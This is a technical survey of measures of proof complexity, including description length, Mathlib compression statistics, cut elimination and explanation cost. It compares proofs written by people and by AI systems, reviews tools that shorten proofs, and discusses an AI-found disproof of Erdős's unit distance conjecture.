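Two more symbols and one more name roughly triple the range. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) use this effect to model mathematics as a whole. They treat a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols and call a named string a macro. Their expansion function f(s) is the largest r such that every string of up to r primitive symbols can be written with at most s symbols, names included. In the example, f(5) = 25.

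They compare two models. In the commutative model the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a string is just a count of each kind of primitive, like a pile of coins. With n kinds of primitive and names for the powers of a base b, they prove that

b^(s/(n(b−1)) − 1) ≤ f(s) ≤ nb · b^(s/(n(b−1))).

The range therefore grows exponentially with s because, as in decimal notation, a number up to r has about log r digits, and each digit takes at most b − 1 symbols. The number of names needed also grows only as log r. More names can shorten texts further. If the library names every square, four symbols are enough for any number, because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. But expressing every number up to a million this way takes 999 names, whereas using powers of 3 takes 12 names and up to 24 symbols.

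In the free model, order matters, as it does in a written proof, and names help much less. A name for nine copies of the letter a is useful in any pile that contains nine a's, but in an ordered string it is useful only where nine a's appear in a row. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names for strings of length ℓ grows no faster than a power of ℓ, then f(s) < ds for some constant d. Under that condition, names extend the range by at most a constant factor.

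The proof is a counting argument. With two letters, there are 2^(ds) = (2^d)^s strings of length ds. The number of ways to write a string of that length with s symbols is at most (Cd^(p+1))^s, where C and p are constants that depend on the supply of names. Since 2^d eventually outgrows any fixed power of d, some strings of length ds cannot be written with s symbols when d is large enough. To avoid this limit, the library needs a number of names that grows almost as fast as the number of strings.

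### Depth and length in Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues then measured an October 2025 version of Mathlib, which has 463,719 items, some of which Lean generates automatically. They treated the basic items of Lean's core library as primitives. They calculated an item's unwrapped length by adding up the unwrapped lengths of everything it refers to, counting each reference separately. An item that refers twice to something of length 10 and once to something of length 100 has an unwrapped length of 120. They measured wrapped length by counting the tokens in the source code, so a call to an automatic tool counts as one token however many steps it produces. An item's depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to a primitive.

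The largest unwrapped length in Mathlib is about 10^104, for an item in algebraic geometry. The typical unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, and depth reaches about 300. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth. Mathlib's contributors evidently keep individual items short and introduce new ones as the subject grows.

Aksenov and colleagues conclude from these data that human mathematics resembles the commutative model. They describe human mathematics as a thin, compressible part of all formal mathematics, most of which cannot be compressed this way. The data fit the commutative model better than the versions of the free model they consider, but they do not rule out the free model. The linear limit applies to writing every possible string, whereas Mathlib contains items that people chose. In the free model, one could name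 the string ab, then name that string written twice, then name the result written twice, and so on. Every definition would have two symbols, and the unwrapped length would double at each level, much as it does in Mathlib. The comparison excludes such cases by assuming that names are spread so thinly among the possible strings that one rarely occurs inside another.

The data show that both lengths can be far from the work a newcomer would face. Unwrapping produces 10^104 symbols because it copies out a definition every time something refers to it, but a person reading Mathlib from the beginning needs to read each definition only once. A better estimate for a reader who starts with nothing is the total wrapped length of all the items that a result depends on, each counted once. This is the length under a two-part code when the library is empty. It is only an upper limit on the length of the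 shortest version, since Aryal found that Mathlib's authors achieve 73% of the compression available within their proofs.

### Theorems that shorten other theorems

Description length could also help decide what belongs in a library. Bengio and Whitammer propose that a new theorem is useful if adding it to the known theorems gives a better summary of everything provable. A good library would be small, measured in bits, and many statements could be proved from it in a few steps. An awkward variant of a known theorem would make the library larger without making more statements provable in a few steps, so it would not belong. They acknowledge that the full calculation would take too much computation, and suggest looking instead at how, and how often, later work uses a theorem.

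In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) discuss the same view of important theorems. They also note that each new abstraction makes proofs shorter but harder to find, because it adds to the number of moves available at every step. A reader checking a finished proof avoids most of that difficulty, since the author has already chosen the moves.

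In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested several such ideas against mathematicians' choices. He used three signs that people had singled out a Mathlib theorem: the documentation lists it among the main results of its file, it appears on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or it has its own name. He then measured how often a prediction ranks a theorem with one of these signs above a theorem without it. Guessing would be right half the time. Later use of a theorem gave the right order in 58% to 63% of pairs. Properties known once the theorem is proved, such as the length of its statement and the depth of the results it rests on, gave the right order in 78% to 83%. Adding later use to those properties made almost no difference.

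For definitions, by contrast, later use was a better predictor of which ones the documentation lists as main than the properties known at the start (68% against 61%). The form of a definition did not predict how much later work would use it. These tests suggest that a score based on use would miss many of the theorems people care about, and that nobody can reliably tell from a new definition alone whether it will be worth learning. They don't refute the idea that a good theorem compresses mathematics, because they concern the usage counts that Bengio and Whitammer suggest as a substitute.

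### When a short text is hard to check

Wrapped length is a fair measure of how much there is to read. Concluding that a text with a short wrapped length is also easy to check requires assuming that the reader understands the names, that unpacking a short description takes little work, that a short statement has a short proof, and that the reader has good reason to trust the library. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the text is short.

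The item `isOpenMap_proj`, in Mathlib's files on vector bundles, has a wrapped length of 7 tokens and an unwrapped length of 10^48. Someone who knows the subject can check those seven tokens at a glance, but someone who doesn't won't understand them. Wrapped length assumes that the reader understands the names, and a large unwrapped length doesn't show when that assumption fails. For example, `infinitesimal_zero` has a wrapped length of 8 tokens and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10^31, but judging by its name it only states that zero is infinitesimal, which is obvious to anyone who knows what the word means.

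The same thing happens with ordinary formulas. To show how cheaply a machine can produce worthless theorems, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, generated this identity and verified it by machine:

Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...)

The first term equals 1, each of the three factors in the second term equals 1, and the right-hand side equals 2, so the identity reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. A reader who remembers the five facts behind it can check it in under a minute, but someone who has never seen the gamma function Γ or the zeta function ζ can't start, although the formula is equally short for both.

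A short description can also take an enormous amount of work to unpack. Kolmogorov complexity is especially misleading in this respect. For any theorem, a program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and print the first that ends in the theorem. This program is only a constant longer than the theorem's statement, so the complexity of the proof it prints is never much greater than the length of the statement, even if the proof has a trillion lines. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman suggest several versions of a ratio of the complexity of a theorem's proof to that of its statement, as a possible sign of the theorem's importance. In one version, both are Kolmogorov complexities. By the same argument, that ratio can't be much more than 1 for any statement complex enough to make the constant negligible, so it can't separate hard theorems from easy ones.

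Description length omits running time, which Charles Bennett's logical depth measures. A text's logical depth is the running time of the shortest program that prints it, or of programs nearly as short. The proof-searching program is short, but it may run for longer than the age of the universe. Levin complexity, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention as a refinement, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A trillion steps add only 40 bits, about as many as it takes to cite two entries in Mathlib.

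Wrapped length is less exposed to this problem because it only allows replacing a name with its definition. For example, a short program computes the digits of π, but no one knows of a repeating pattern in them that would be worth naming. Aksenov and colleagues note that replacing names takes time at most proportional to the length of the result, and conclude that texts which compress well this way have low logical depth. Even so, the result may have 10^104 symbols. Automatic tools also reintroduce hidden work, since one token can start a long search.

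The length of a statement is a poor guide to the length of its proof. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". One way to prove that a formula is never true is to try every combination of values, but 100 variables have about 10^30 combinations. Aksenov and colleagues argue that for typical formulas that are never true, no proof is much shorter than this exhaustive check, whatever definitions the library contains. They appeal to P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But P ≠ NP does not by itself rule out short proofs that are hard to find. The argument needs the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which is equivalent to saying that no proof system gives short proofs for all such formulas. Even this would establish only that some of them lack short proofs, and the claim about typical ones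 needs a further assumption.

For another family of statements, logicians have proved that short proofs do not exist. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let Con_T(n) be the statement that T has no proof of length n that ends in a contradiction. Writing n in binary takes about log n digits, so the statement is very short. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds on the length of its proofs. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that any proof of it in T has length at least n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. Pudlák later raised this bound to the order of n/(log n)² for a proof system that lets one name an object once its existence is proved. For many theories, he also found proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of n.

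The lower bound adapts Gödel's incompleteness argument. It uses a sentence stating that it has no proof in T of length n or less. If such a proof existed, the sentence would be false, and T could prove that the proof exists, making T inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true, and any proof of it is longer than n. Pudlák explains that a short argument derives this sentence from Con_T(n), so a proof of Con_T(n) can't be very short either. If n is 2^100, n takes about 100 binary digits to write, while the proof needs on the order of 10^26 symbols. According to Aksenov and colleagues, no system of definitions can avoid this. They use the example to show that a long proof of a short statement need not be interesting, and propose a PageRank-style score that also considers which statements other results depend on.

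Adding one entry to the library would remove nearly all of that length. If L contains the general statement that T never proves a contradiction, Con_T(n) follows by substituting the number n, and the proof is only about log n long. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this entry, so the reader needs some other reason to accept it. The score falls by the same amount whether or not the reader has such a reason. Pudlák remarks that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a theory that we had no prior reason to believe was consistent.

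*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only a very weak theory and asks for evidence that ordinary arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Pudlák and others conjecture that in weak theories the shortest proofs of such statements grow faster than any power of n. If they are right, any proof the sceptic would accept rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

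## Proof size when lemmas are reused

Description length measures how much there is to read, but a person checking a proof has to follow its steps, and the number of steps depends on whether the proof can reuse earlier results. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes two forms. In tree form, each line can support only one later line, so an author who needs a result four times has to prove it four times. In sequence form, the author proves the result once, and any number of later lines can refer back to it. A proof in sequence form can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each line to the lines that use it. The tree size of a proof is its number of steps in tree form, and its graph size is its number of distinct steps.

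The two sizes can differ enormously. If each line after the first in a 30-line proof uses the line before it twice, the graph size is 30, but the tree size is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^29, or about a billion. The figure of 10^104 symbols that Aksenov and colleagues found for one Mathlib item is also a tree size. Graph size is closer to the work of a reader who remembers what they have already checked.

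This exponential growth comes from plain copying and is avoidable. Pudlák notes that in a standard logical system, an author can turn any proof written as a sequence into a tree whose size is at most a fixed power of the original size. One way is to join all the lines so far into a single long statement and carry it forward, so that no later line needs to refer back.

### When naming a result saves length

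Suppose an argument uses the same p-step subproof u times. Writing it out each time takes u × p steps. Proving it once as a lemma or an inline claim takes p steps, plus one to name it and one for each use, for a total of p + u + 1.

| Steps in the subproof (p) | Uses (u) | Written out each time | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 55 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 53 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
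| 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Naming a lemma that takes p steps to prove and is used u times shortens the full proof when (u − 1) × p is greater than u + 1. The same condition determines when naming a piece of text shortens a two-part code. Naming a lemma that is used only once always makes the proof two steps longer.

If a lemma is outside the library, a score also has to include the work of checking it. Full charging counts every such lemma once, at its full size. A reuse charge divides the lemma's size by its number of uses and adds one share to the score of each result that uses it. For example, suppose four theorems each take 10 steps and cite the same 50-step lemma. Under full charging, each theorem scored on its own gets 10 + 50 = 60. With a reuse charge, each gets 10 + 50/4 = 22.5.

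The four reuse scores add up to 90, the number of steps needed to check the lemma and all four theorems. Someone who checks only one theorem still has to follow 60 steps, even if another 96 theorems cite the lemma and each theorem's reuse score falls to 10.5. The reuse score therefore helps decide whether to add a lemma to a library, but full charging better estimates the work for a person who has one output to check.

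### The price of doing without lemmas

In principle, a proof doesn't need inline claims. Proof theorists call an inline claim a cut, and removing one means replacing each use of the claim with its proof. In Aryal's example, a proof of a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c first establishes a ≤ c as an inline claim. The argument uses this claim only once, so removing it just moves its proof into the last step. Removing a claim that is used several times copies its proof once for each use, while removing an unused claim deletes its proof.

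In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that this process, called cut elimination, can remove every cut from a proof in ordinary first-order logic. Every statement in the resulting proof is a part of the theorem, except that particular values may replace its variables. A reader therefore never meets a concept that the theorem doesn't mention. This should suit someone with a small library, but removing the cuts can make the proof longer.

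For example, suppose a property L holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next one. An author who cannot use induction wants to prove that L holds of 2^100. The direct proof goes through every number up to 2^100, which takes about 10^30 steps. A much shorter proof introduces the concept of a safe jump, which is a number x such that adding x to any number with property L gives another number with property L. The number 1 is a safe jump. If x is a safe jump, so is 2x, because adding 2x is the same as adding x twice. The author proves this lemma once and applies it 100 times to show that 2^100 is a safe jump. Since L holds of 0, it then also holds of 2^100. The direct proof is just as long when measured by graph size, because each of its steps is about a different number.

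More elaborate lemmas shorten proofs far more. Statman's *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem* (1979) and Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) showed that no fixed number of repeated exponentials limits how much a proof can grow when its lemmas are removed. Orevkov used a series of theorems about a relation P(x, y, z), which can be read as x + 2^y = z. Each theorem assumes that it is always possible to add 1 and that adding 2^y twice is the same as adding 2^(y+1), and concludes that a tower of powers of 2 exists. In the sixth theorem, the numbers in the tower are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and 2^(2^65,536).

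Orevkov's sixth theorem has a 253-line proof with cuts, but a proof by resolution, a method common in automatic provers, needs at least 10^19,200 clauses. In *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, Buss (2012) showed that, in the worst case, removing cuts increases proof size by a stack of exponentials whose height is, up to a constant, the nesting depth of logical symbols in the original proof.

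*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) draws a practical conclusion from this kind of growth. As Aryal describes it, the paper gives an inference that can be proved in a few pages with a handful of lemmas, and shows that any proof without cuts would be too long to write down in the physical universe. In such a case, people can do without lemmas only in principle, because nobody could write or check the cut-free proof.

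Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs, as Gödel's speed-up theorem shows. First-order arithmetic makes statements about all numbers, second-order arithmetic also about all sets of numbers, and so on. Kurt Gödel announced the theorem in 1936, and Buss (2021) states it in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. For any computable function f, some theorem that can be proved at two neighbouring levels has a proof of n steps at the higher level but needs more than f(n) steps at the lower one. Gödel never gave a proof. Others proved versions that count symbols or restrict the language. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for step counts in ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication. He also showed that a family of theorems can all have proofs within a fixed number of steps at the higher level, even though no fixed number is enough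 at the lower level.

For a library-relative cost, shortening a proof with a lemma is very different from shortening it with a stronger axiom. Anyone can check a lemma from the axioms they already accept, and full charging includes that work. A stronger axiom, such as the consistency of T, has no proof from those axioms, and no count of steps includes the work of deciding whether to accept it.

### How much inline claims save in practice

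Aryal measured whether authors' inline claims actually shorten their proofs. Suppose a proof contains four kinds of material:

- 20 steps that occur once and have no name;
- a 50-step piece that the author names and uses four times;
- a 50-step piece that the author names and uses once;
- a 40-step piece that the author writes out three times without naming it.

| Version of the proof | Size |
|---|---|
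| As written | 20 + 55 + 52 + 120 = 247 |
| Without any inline claims | 20 + 200 + 50 + 120 = 390 |
| With only the author's claims that save length | 20 + 55 + 50 + 120 = 245 |
| With every repeated piece named where that saves length | 20 + 55 + 50 + 44 = 169 |

Aryal defines three quantities, all in bits, so that one bit means a factor of two:

cut compression = log₂(size without inline claims / size as written)

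compressibility = log₂(size without inline claims / size with only the useful claims)

redundancy = log₂(size as written / size with only the useful claims)

In the example, cut compression is log₂(390/247) = 0.66, compressibility is log₂(390/245) = 0.67, and redundancy is log₂(247/245) = 0.01. Cut compression always equals compressibility minus redundancy. A negative cut compression means the proof is longer with its inline claims than without them.

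Compressibility counts only pieces that the author named, so it misses the 40-step piece. Aryal's program therefore also looks for every repeated subproof, which gives an available saving of log₂(390/169) = 1.21 bits. The author's useful claims save 0.67 of those bits, so the realised compression is about 56%. For a collection, Aryal adds up the bits over all proofs before dividing. Some proofs would be more than 2^300 times as long without inline claims, so instead of writing these versions out, the program stores each distinct piece once and calculates the exact size from the number of copies.

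The table gives results for proofs of at least ten steps. People wrote the proofs in the first two rows, and AI systems wrote the rest. The Putnam and IMO rows cover problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American university competition, and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Collection | Number of proofs | Proofs with an inline claim | Claims with more than one use | Proofs longer with their claims than without | Realised compression | Realised compression, proofs without automation |
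|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 25% | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 22% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 16% | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 9% | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 10% | 67% | 30% | – |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 12% | 55% | 33% | – |

Much of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because OpenAI's proofs more often contain inline claims. In all three groups, most proofs with inline claims would be shorter without them: about 85% for OpenAI, 79% for human research code and 76% for Mathlib.

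The extra length is also small. By Aryal's averages, inline claims make a typical OpenAI proof about 2.5% longer and a typical Mathlib proof about 1% longer. The increase is about 12% for the sphere-packing project. None of the collections shows an increase close to those in the cases that Orevkov and Boolos constructed. Even if naming a subproof added no length, sharing repeated subproofs could halve the size of only 2.1% of Mathlib's proofs.

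### Checks on these results

Automatic tools could explain part of the gap in realised compression. Tools such as `omega` insert certificates that may repeat themselves many times, and authors can't name anything inside them. OpenAI's proofs use such tools 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. The gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to 31 when only proofs without these tools are compared, and human research code then has almost the same realised compression as Mathlib. Excluding proofs that use the tools hardly changes the difference in redundancy between OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's. With or without them, a randomly chosen OpenAI project has a higher average redundancy than a randomly chosen Mathlib project about 95% of the time.

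Longer proofs might be harder to arrange well, so Aryal grouped proofs by their size without inline claims. He found that Mathlib realises more of the available compression than OpenAI in every group above 30 steps. He also checked his program against theorems that its output has to obey. One of them restricts which inline claims can produce further cuts when removed. At first, more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs seemed to violate it, so the program had to be wrong. After several corrections, all 1,100 relevant Mathlib proofs obeyed the theorem.

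Some Mathlib proofs could also be much shorter than their authors made them. The proof that a certain 8-by-8 matrix, the Cartan matrix of E₈, has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps without inline claims, and the ones its author wrote don't reduce that number. Naming every repeated piece worth naming would reduce it to 21,052 steps. A tool generated the repetition, so a person who trusts the tool wouldn't read any of those steps.

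Aryal applied the same idea to named lemmas by treating each project's own lemmas as inline claims. With 94 OpenAI projects, the difference in savings between OpenAI and Mathlib projects was not statistically significant, although an early sample of 67 OpenAI projects had seemed to save more. Replacing every use of a lemma with its proof would make the median Mathlib project about 2.1 times as long and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as long. Named lemmas therefore save much more than inline claims do in both human and AI work.

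The most important limitation of realised compression is that it counts two subproofs as a repetition only if they are identical. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this misses. A proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s has one part showing that everything in s ∩ t is in t ∩ s, and another showing the reverse. The two parts are the same except that s and t are swapped, so one general lemma would cover both, but a search for identical pieces finds no repetition. The lemma about safe jumps is also general, and each of its 100 uses is about a different number. Realised compression therefore measures how well authors avoid literal repetition, and gives little information about whether they found the right general lemma.

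### Reuse across whole libraries

In their Lean Census, Asher and Pellegrino measured reuse across entire libraries. They counted the inline claims in each theorem's source code and calculated the share of each library's text that is in declarations the library uses exactly once.

| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text in declarations used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% |
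| CSLib (computer science) | people | 0.31 | 36% |
| PhysLib (physics) | people | 0.64 | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% |

All four AI-written libraries have more inline claims per theorem than the three human-written ones. Their proofs are also longer, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17. The difference in reuse is less clear, because the human-written PhysLib has more text in single-use declarations than FormalFrontier or Tau Ceti. The reuse charge for a single-use declaration equals its full charge, and such declarations contain more than half the text in CSLib Frontier and Atlas. Asher and Pellegrino found that most of these declarations feed into others, forming chains of single-use lemmas. Each chain is a long proof that an author has divided into steps that no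 other proof uses.

Authorship alone may not explain these differences. The one-off proofs in Mathlib's Archive and Counterexamples have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. This suggests that authors use more inline claims when proving a particular result than when building a library for others. But in every library, theorems that other declarations use have more inline claims than unused ones, so the excess in AI-written libraries doesn't come only from final results that nobody was meant to build on.

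Subject matter could also contribute, since the number of inline claims per theorem varies by a factor of 17 across Mathlib's areas. CSLib Frontier has about five times as many per theorem as CSLib, which covers the same subject, but CSLib Frontier is also much larger and has different aims. The count is crude because a one-line claim that helps an automatic tool counts the same as a claim with a substantial proof.

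### Tools that shorten proofs

Tools can remove a lot of avoidable length from AI-written proofs. ProofOptimizer, built by Gu and colleagues, uses a language model to propose shorter versions of a proof and Lean to reject invalid ones, then repeats the process on the shortest version so far. It cut the length of proofs from the AI prover Goedel-Prover-V2 by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 57.2% on the harder PutnamBench. It also shortened four Olympiad proofs from another system by 44% to 54%.

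In one case, ProofOptimizer reduced a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The theorem gives the difference between 22/7 and π as an integral. The original proof names a series of small intermediate algebraic facts, while the new one states only the identity obtained by dividing one polynomial by another and leaves the rest to automatic tools. The new version is probably easier for a person to follow, because the identity is the main idea.

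Other shortened proofs may just hide more work. Gu and colleagues found that Lean checked most of their shortened proofs faster, but some became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. When they selected versions by estimated running time instead of length, the slow ones disappeared and the proofs were only slightly longer.

In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) describes a tool that shortens proofs and has no language model at its core. The tool tries a fixed set of automatic commands at each point where a proof completes a goal, and deletes claims and commands that do nothing. Running it repeatedly shortened Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs by 27.5% and its PutnamBench proofs by 16.1%. A single run shortened Mathlib's proofs by only 0.27%. Deletions made up about 52% of the edits and replacements about 48%.

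LeanPolish removed less from the proofs of more advanced provers. It shortened AxiomProver's Putnam 2025 proofs by 1.3%, and the IMO 2025 proofs of a system called Aristotle by at most 0.5%, which is close to the figure for Mathlib. Yet in Aryal's data, most of these two systems' proofs are longer with their inline claims than without them. The two results are compatible because LeanPolish removes unused claims, whereas most of the redundancy Aryal found comes from claims used exactly once, which a proof can rely on without being any shorter for them.

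LeanPolish can also merge similar inline claims into one general claim, but these merges make up only 0.8% of its edits, and Bourigault found no overall saving from them. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings from comparing many proofs from the same project. Its tool, which works in the proof assistant Rocq, records which steps depend on which, ignores differences in naming and order, and turns recurring patterns into new commands. These commands shortened proofs by 26%, compared with 9% for an earlier method. The savings show that proofs share more structure than a search for identical pieces can find, but a reader has to learn each new command before the shorter text helps.

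### When a lemma that saves no length helps

About 74% of the inline claims in Mathlib are used exactly once, so they make proofs slightly longer. Mathlib's contributors and reviewers generally value short proofs, so they evidently have other reasons for keeping these claims. One likely reason is that readers can see from a claim what the next group of steps is meant to achieve. They can then check those steps separately, or skip them if the claim is obvious.

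Stating a claim inline also reduces how much the reader has to remember, because it marks what they need to keep. Pudlák describes measuring this by the smallest blackboard on which someone could present the proof, if each line has to stay until the last step that uses it. For a 500-line proof in ten parts, about 60 lines of space are enough if the later parts use only the conclusion of each earlier one, since the lecturer can erase everything else. If any line might be needed until the end, the lecturer needs space for all 500. The first proof is much easier to follow, although both are the same length.

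The philosopher Gottlob Frege made a related objection in 1893, which Buss (2021) quotes: "The length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard." Frege pointed out that an author can make a proof look short by leaving out steps, which is acceptable if the aim is only to convince the reader that the theorem is true. A reader who wants to understand why each step is evident also needs the intermediate steps.

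Proof-Refactor provides some evidence that better organisation and shorter text are different goals. In this system, AI agents extract fragments of a proof, design more general lemmas from them, prove the lemmas and rebuild the original proof. Fu and colleagues compared it with a standard AI refactoring tool on 108 AI-written proofs, using another AI as a judge. On the 12 proofs of Putnam 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor removed 4.5% of the words and the standard tool removed 8.3%, but the judge gave Proof-Refactor a higher average score for human readability (4.26 against 3.99). On the 96 PutnamBench proofs, Proof-Refactor scored higher for readability and removed more words.

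These scores are only weak evidence about human readers. When people reviewed 28 of the problems using the same criteria, they preferred the same version as the AI judge in 75% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fu and colleagues also warn that rewarding the number of lemmas could produce "fake modularity". Their criteria penalise lemmas that merely wrap another result or are never used.

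Counting the steps that naming a result adds can partly separate useful claims from clutter. A claim used once adds two steps whatever its size, which lengthens a 50-step subproof by 4% but triples the length of a one-step subproof. In Aryal's data, a typical redundant claim in OpenAI's proofs is a single equation that `omega` proves and the argument uses once. A size score therefore penalises many trivial claims heavily and a few substantial ones very little. The score can still mislead about individual claims, since a one-line equation may be the fact that a reader would otherwise have missed.

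## Explanation cost: teaching the missing concepts, then checking the rest

Explanation cost includes the work of learning new concepts, which description length and proof size leave out. For a reader who knows a library L, it has two terms:

explanation cost of x given L = (cost of teaching M) + (cost of checking x given L and M),

where M is the set of concepts that the argument uses and the reader lacks. Hours of the reader's time are a natural unit for both terms. M includes the prerequisites of each new concept and counts each prerequisite once, so two concepts that share a prerequisite cost less to teach together than separately. If a result has several proofs, its explanation cost is the lowest sum among them.

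The formula has the same form as a two-part code, but the length of a definition is a poor estimate of the effort needed to teach it. A student can copy a one-line definition in seconds and still need weeks of examples before they can use it.

### When a new concept pays for itself

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader can check a result in 12 hours with only familiar concepts. A shorter proof takes 3 hours to check but uses a new concept that takes 40 hours to learn. Nine similar results follow, and the concept shortens the proof of each by the same amount.

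| Results checked | Hours with familiar concepts | Hours with the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 |
| 4 | 48 | 52 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 |
| 10 | 120 | 70 |

For one result, checking the longer proof takes less than a third as long as learning the concept and checking the shorter proof. Learning the concept takes 40 hours once and saves 9 hours per result, so it saves time overall from the fifth result onward. A colleague who already knows the concept should choose the shorter proof even for one result.

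A score for a single output counts the full 40 hours against that output, so it would rank the longer proof first even when the reader will go on to check nine more outputs. Scoring the whole batch together would rank the two methods correctly, but someone has to know or guess how many similar results are coming.

### What a reader spends besides length

The hours a reader needs include everything that slows the reader down, but nobody can calculate them from a text. Mathematicians and philosophers have described several features of an argument, besides its length, that should affect how long a reader needs.

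The width of a proof, a term from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is how much the reader has to hold in mind at once. Pudlák's blackboard measures much the same thing for formal proofs. A long argument can have less width than a short one. For example, adding a hundred numbers in one's head takes longer than multiplying two four-digit numbers, but most people find the addition easier because they only have to remember a running total, rather than several partial results.

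Another question is whether anyone can take in the whole argument. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey this proof, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to verify it, but that a proof they can't survey is still a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs also rely on something like an experiment whenever they include a calculation. Teller's distinction is the useful one for measuring cost because it makes surveyability depend on what readers can do.

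The logician Jeremy Avigad has studied modularity, a term he takes from software design. The parts of a modular proof depend on each other only through a few clearly stated facts, so a reader can check one part without remembering the details of the others. This reduces width. It can also reduce the teaching term, because different people can check different parts, and each person needs only the concepts in their own.

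### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved his conjecture about the answer. The result has several versions that differ in what they require of the reader.

A row of equally spaced points gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by counting pairs at a longer distance in the grid, then shrinking the whole grid so that this distance becomes 1. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and dividing every coordinate by √65 turns those distances into 1. Multiplying 65 = 5 × 13 by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of such neighbors to 32, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. The best choice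 of primes gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Terence Tao explains the improvement with a rough calculation. Each construction takes its points from a number system of some degree D, which is how many ordinary whole numbers it takes to specify one element. The grid has degree 2. Suppose the construction uses t primes of size about T. In a good case, they split into Dt factors, which form Dt/2 pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) directions in which a point has a neighbor at the right distance. The arrangement needs about n = T^(Dt/2) points, so the number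 of pairs is about

n × 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2/log T).

Erdős kept D fixed and used more and more primes, so T had to grow, and the gain faded. The model instead kept the primes fixed and let D grow, so the gain stayed the same.

Numbers in these systems can factor in more than one way. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and a large one could cancel the gain. To avoid this, the model used Golod–Shafarevich towers, infinite sequences of number systems in which the class number grows slowly enough. Number theorists have known about these towers since the 1960s.

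### What the digest changed

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* is an edited account of the proof that also reprints the model's original answer. Nine mathematicians then wrote a simplified version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a complete proof followed by comments from each author. The company Logical Intelligence translated the result into Lean with its AI prover and describes the work in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026).

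| Version | Length | What the reader has to know or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | under 3 pages | class field theory, with standard facts stated but not referenced |
| Edited account | 18 pages | the same theory, with definitions and references |
| Digest | about 4 pages | a graduate course in algebraic number theory and some textbook theorems |
| Lean version | 33,087 lines | Mathlib and two textbook theorems |

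The digest is much shorter than the edited account but longer than the original answer. Its main advantage over that answer is a simpler argument.

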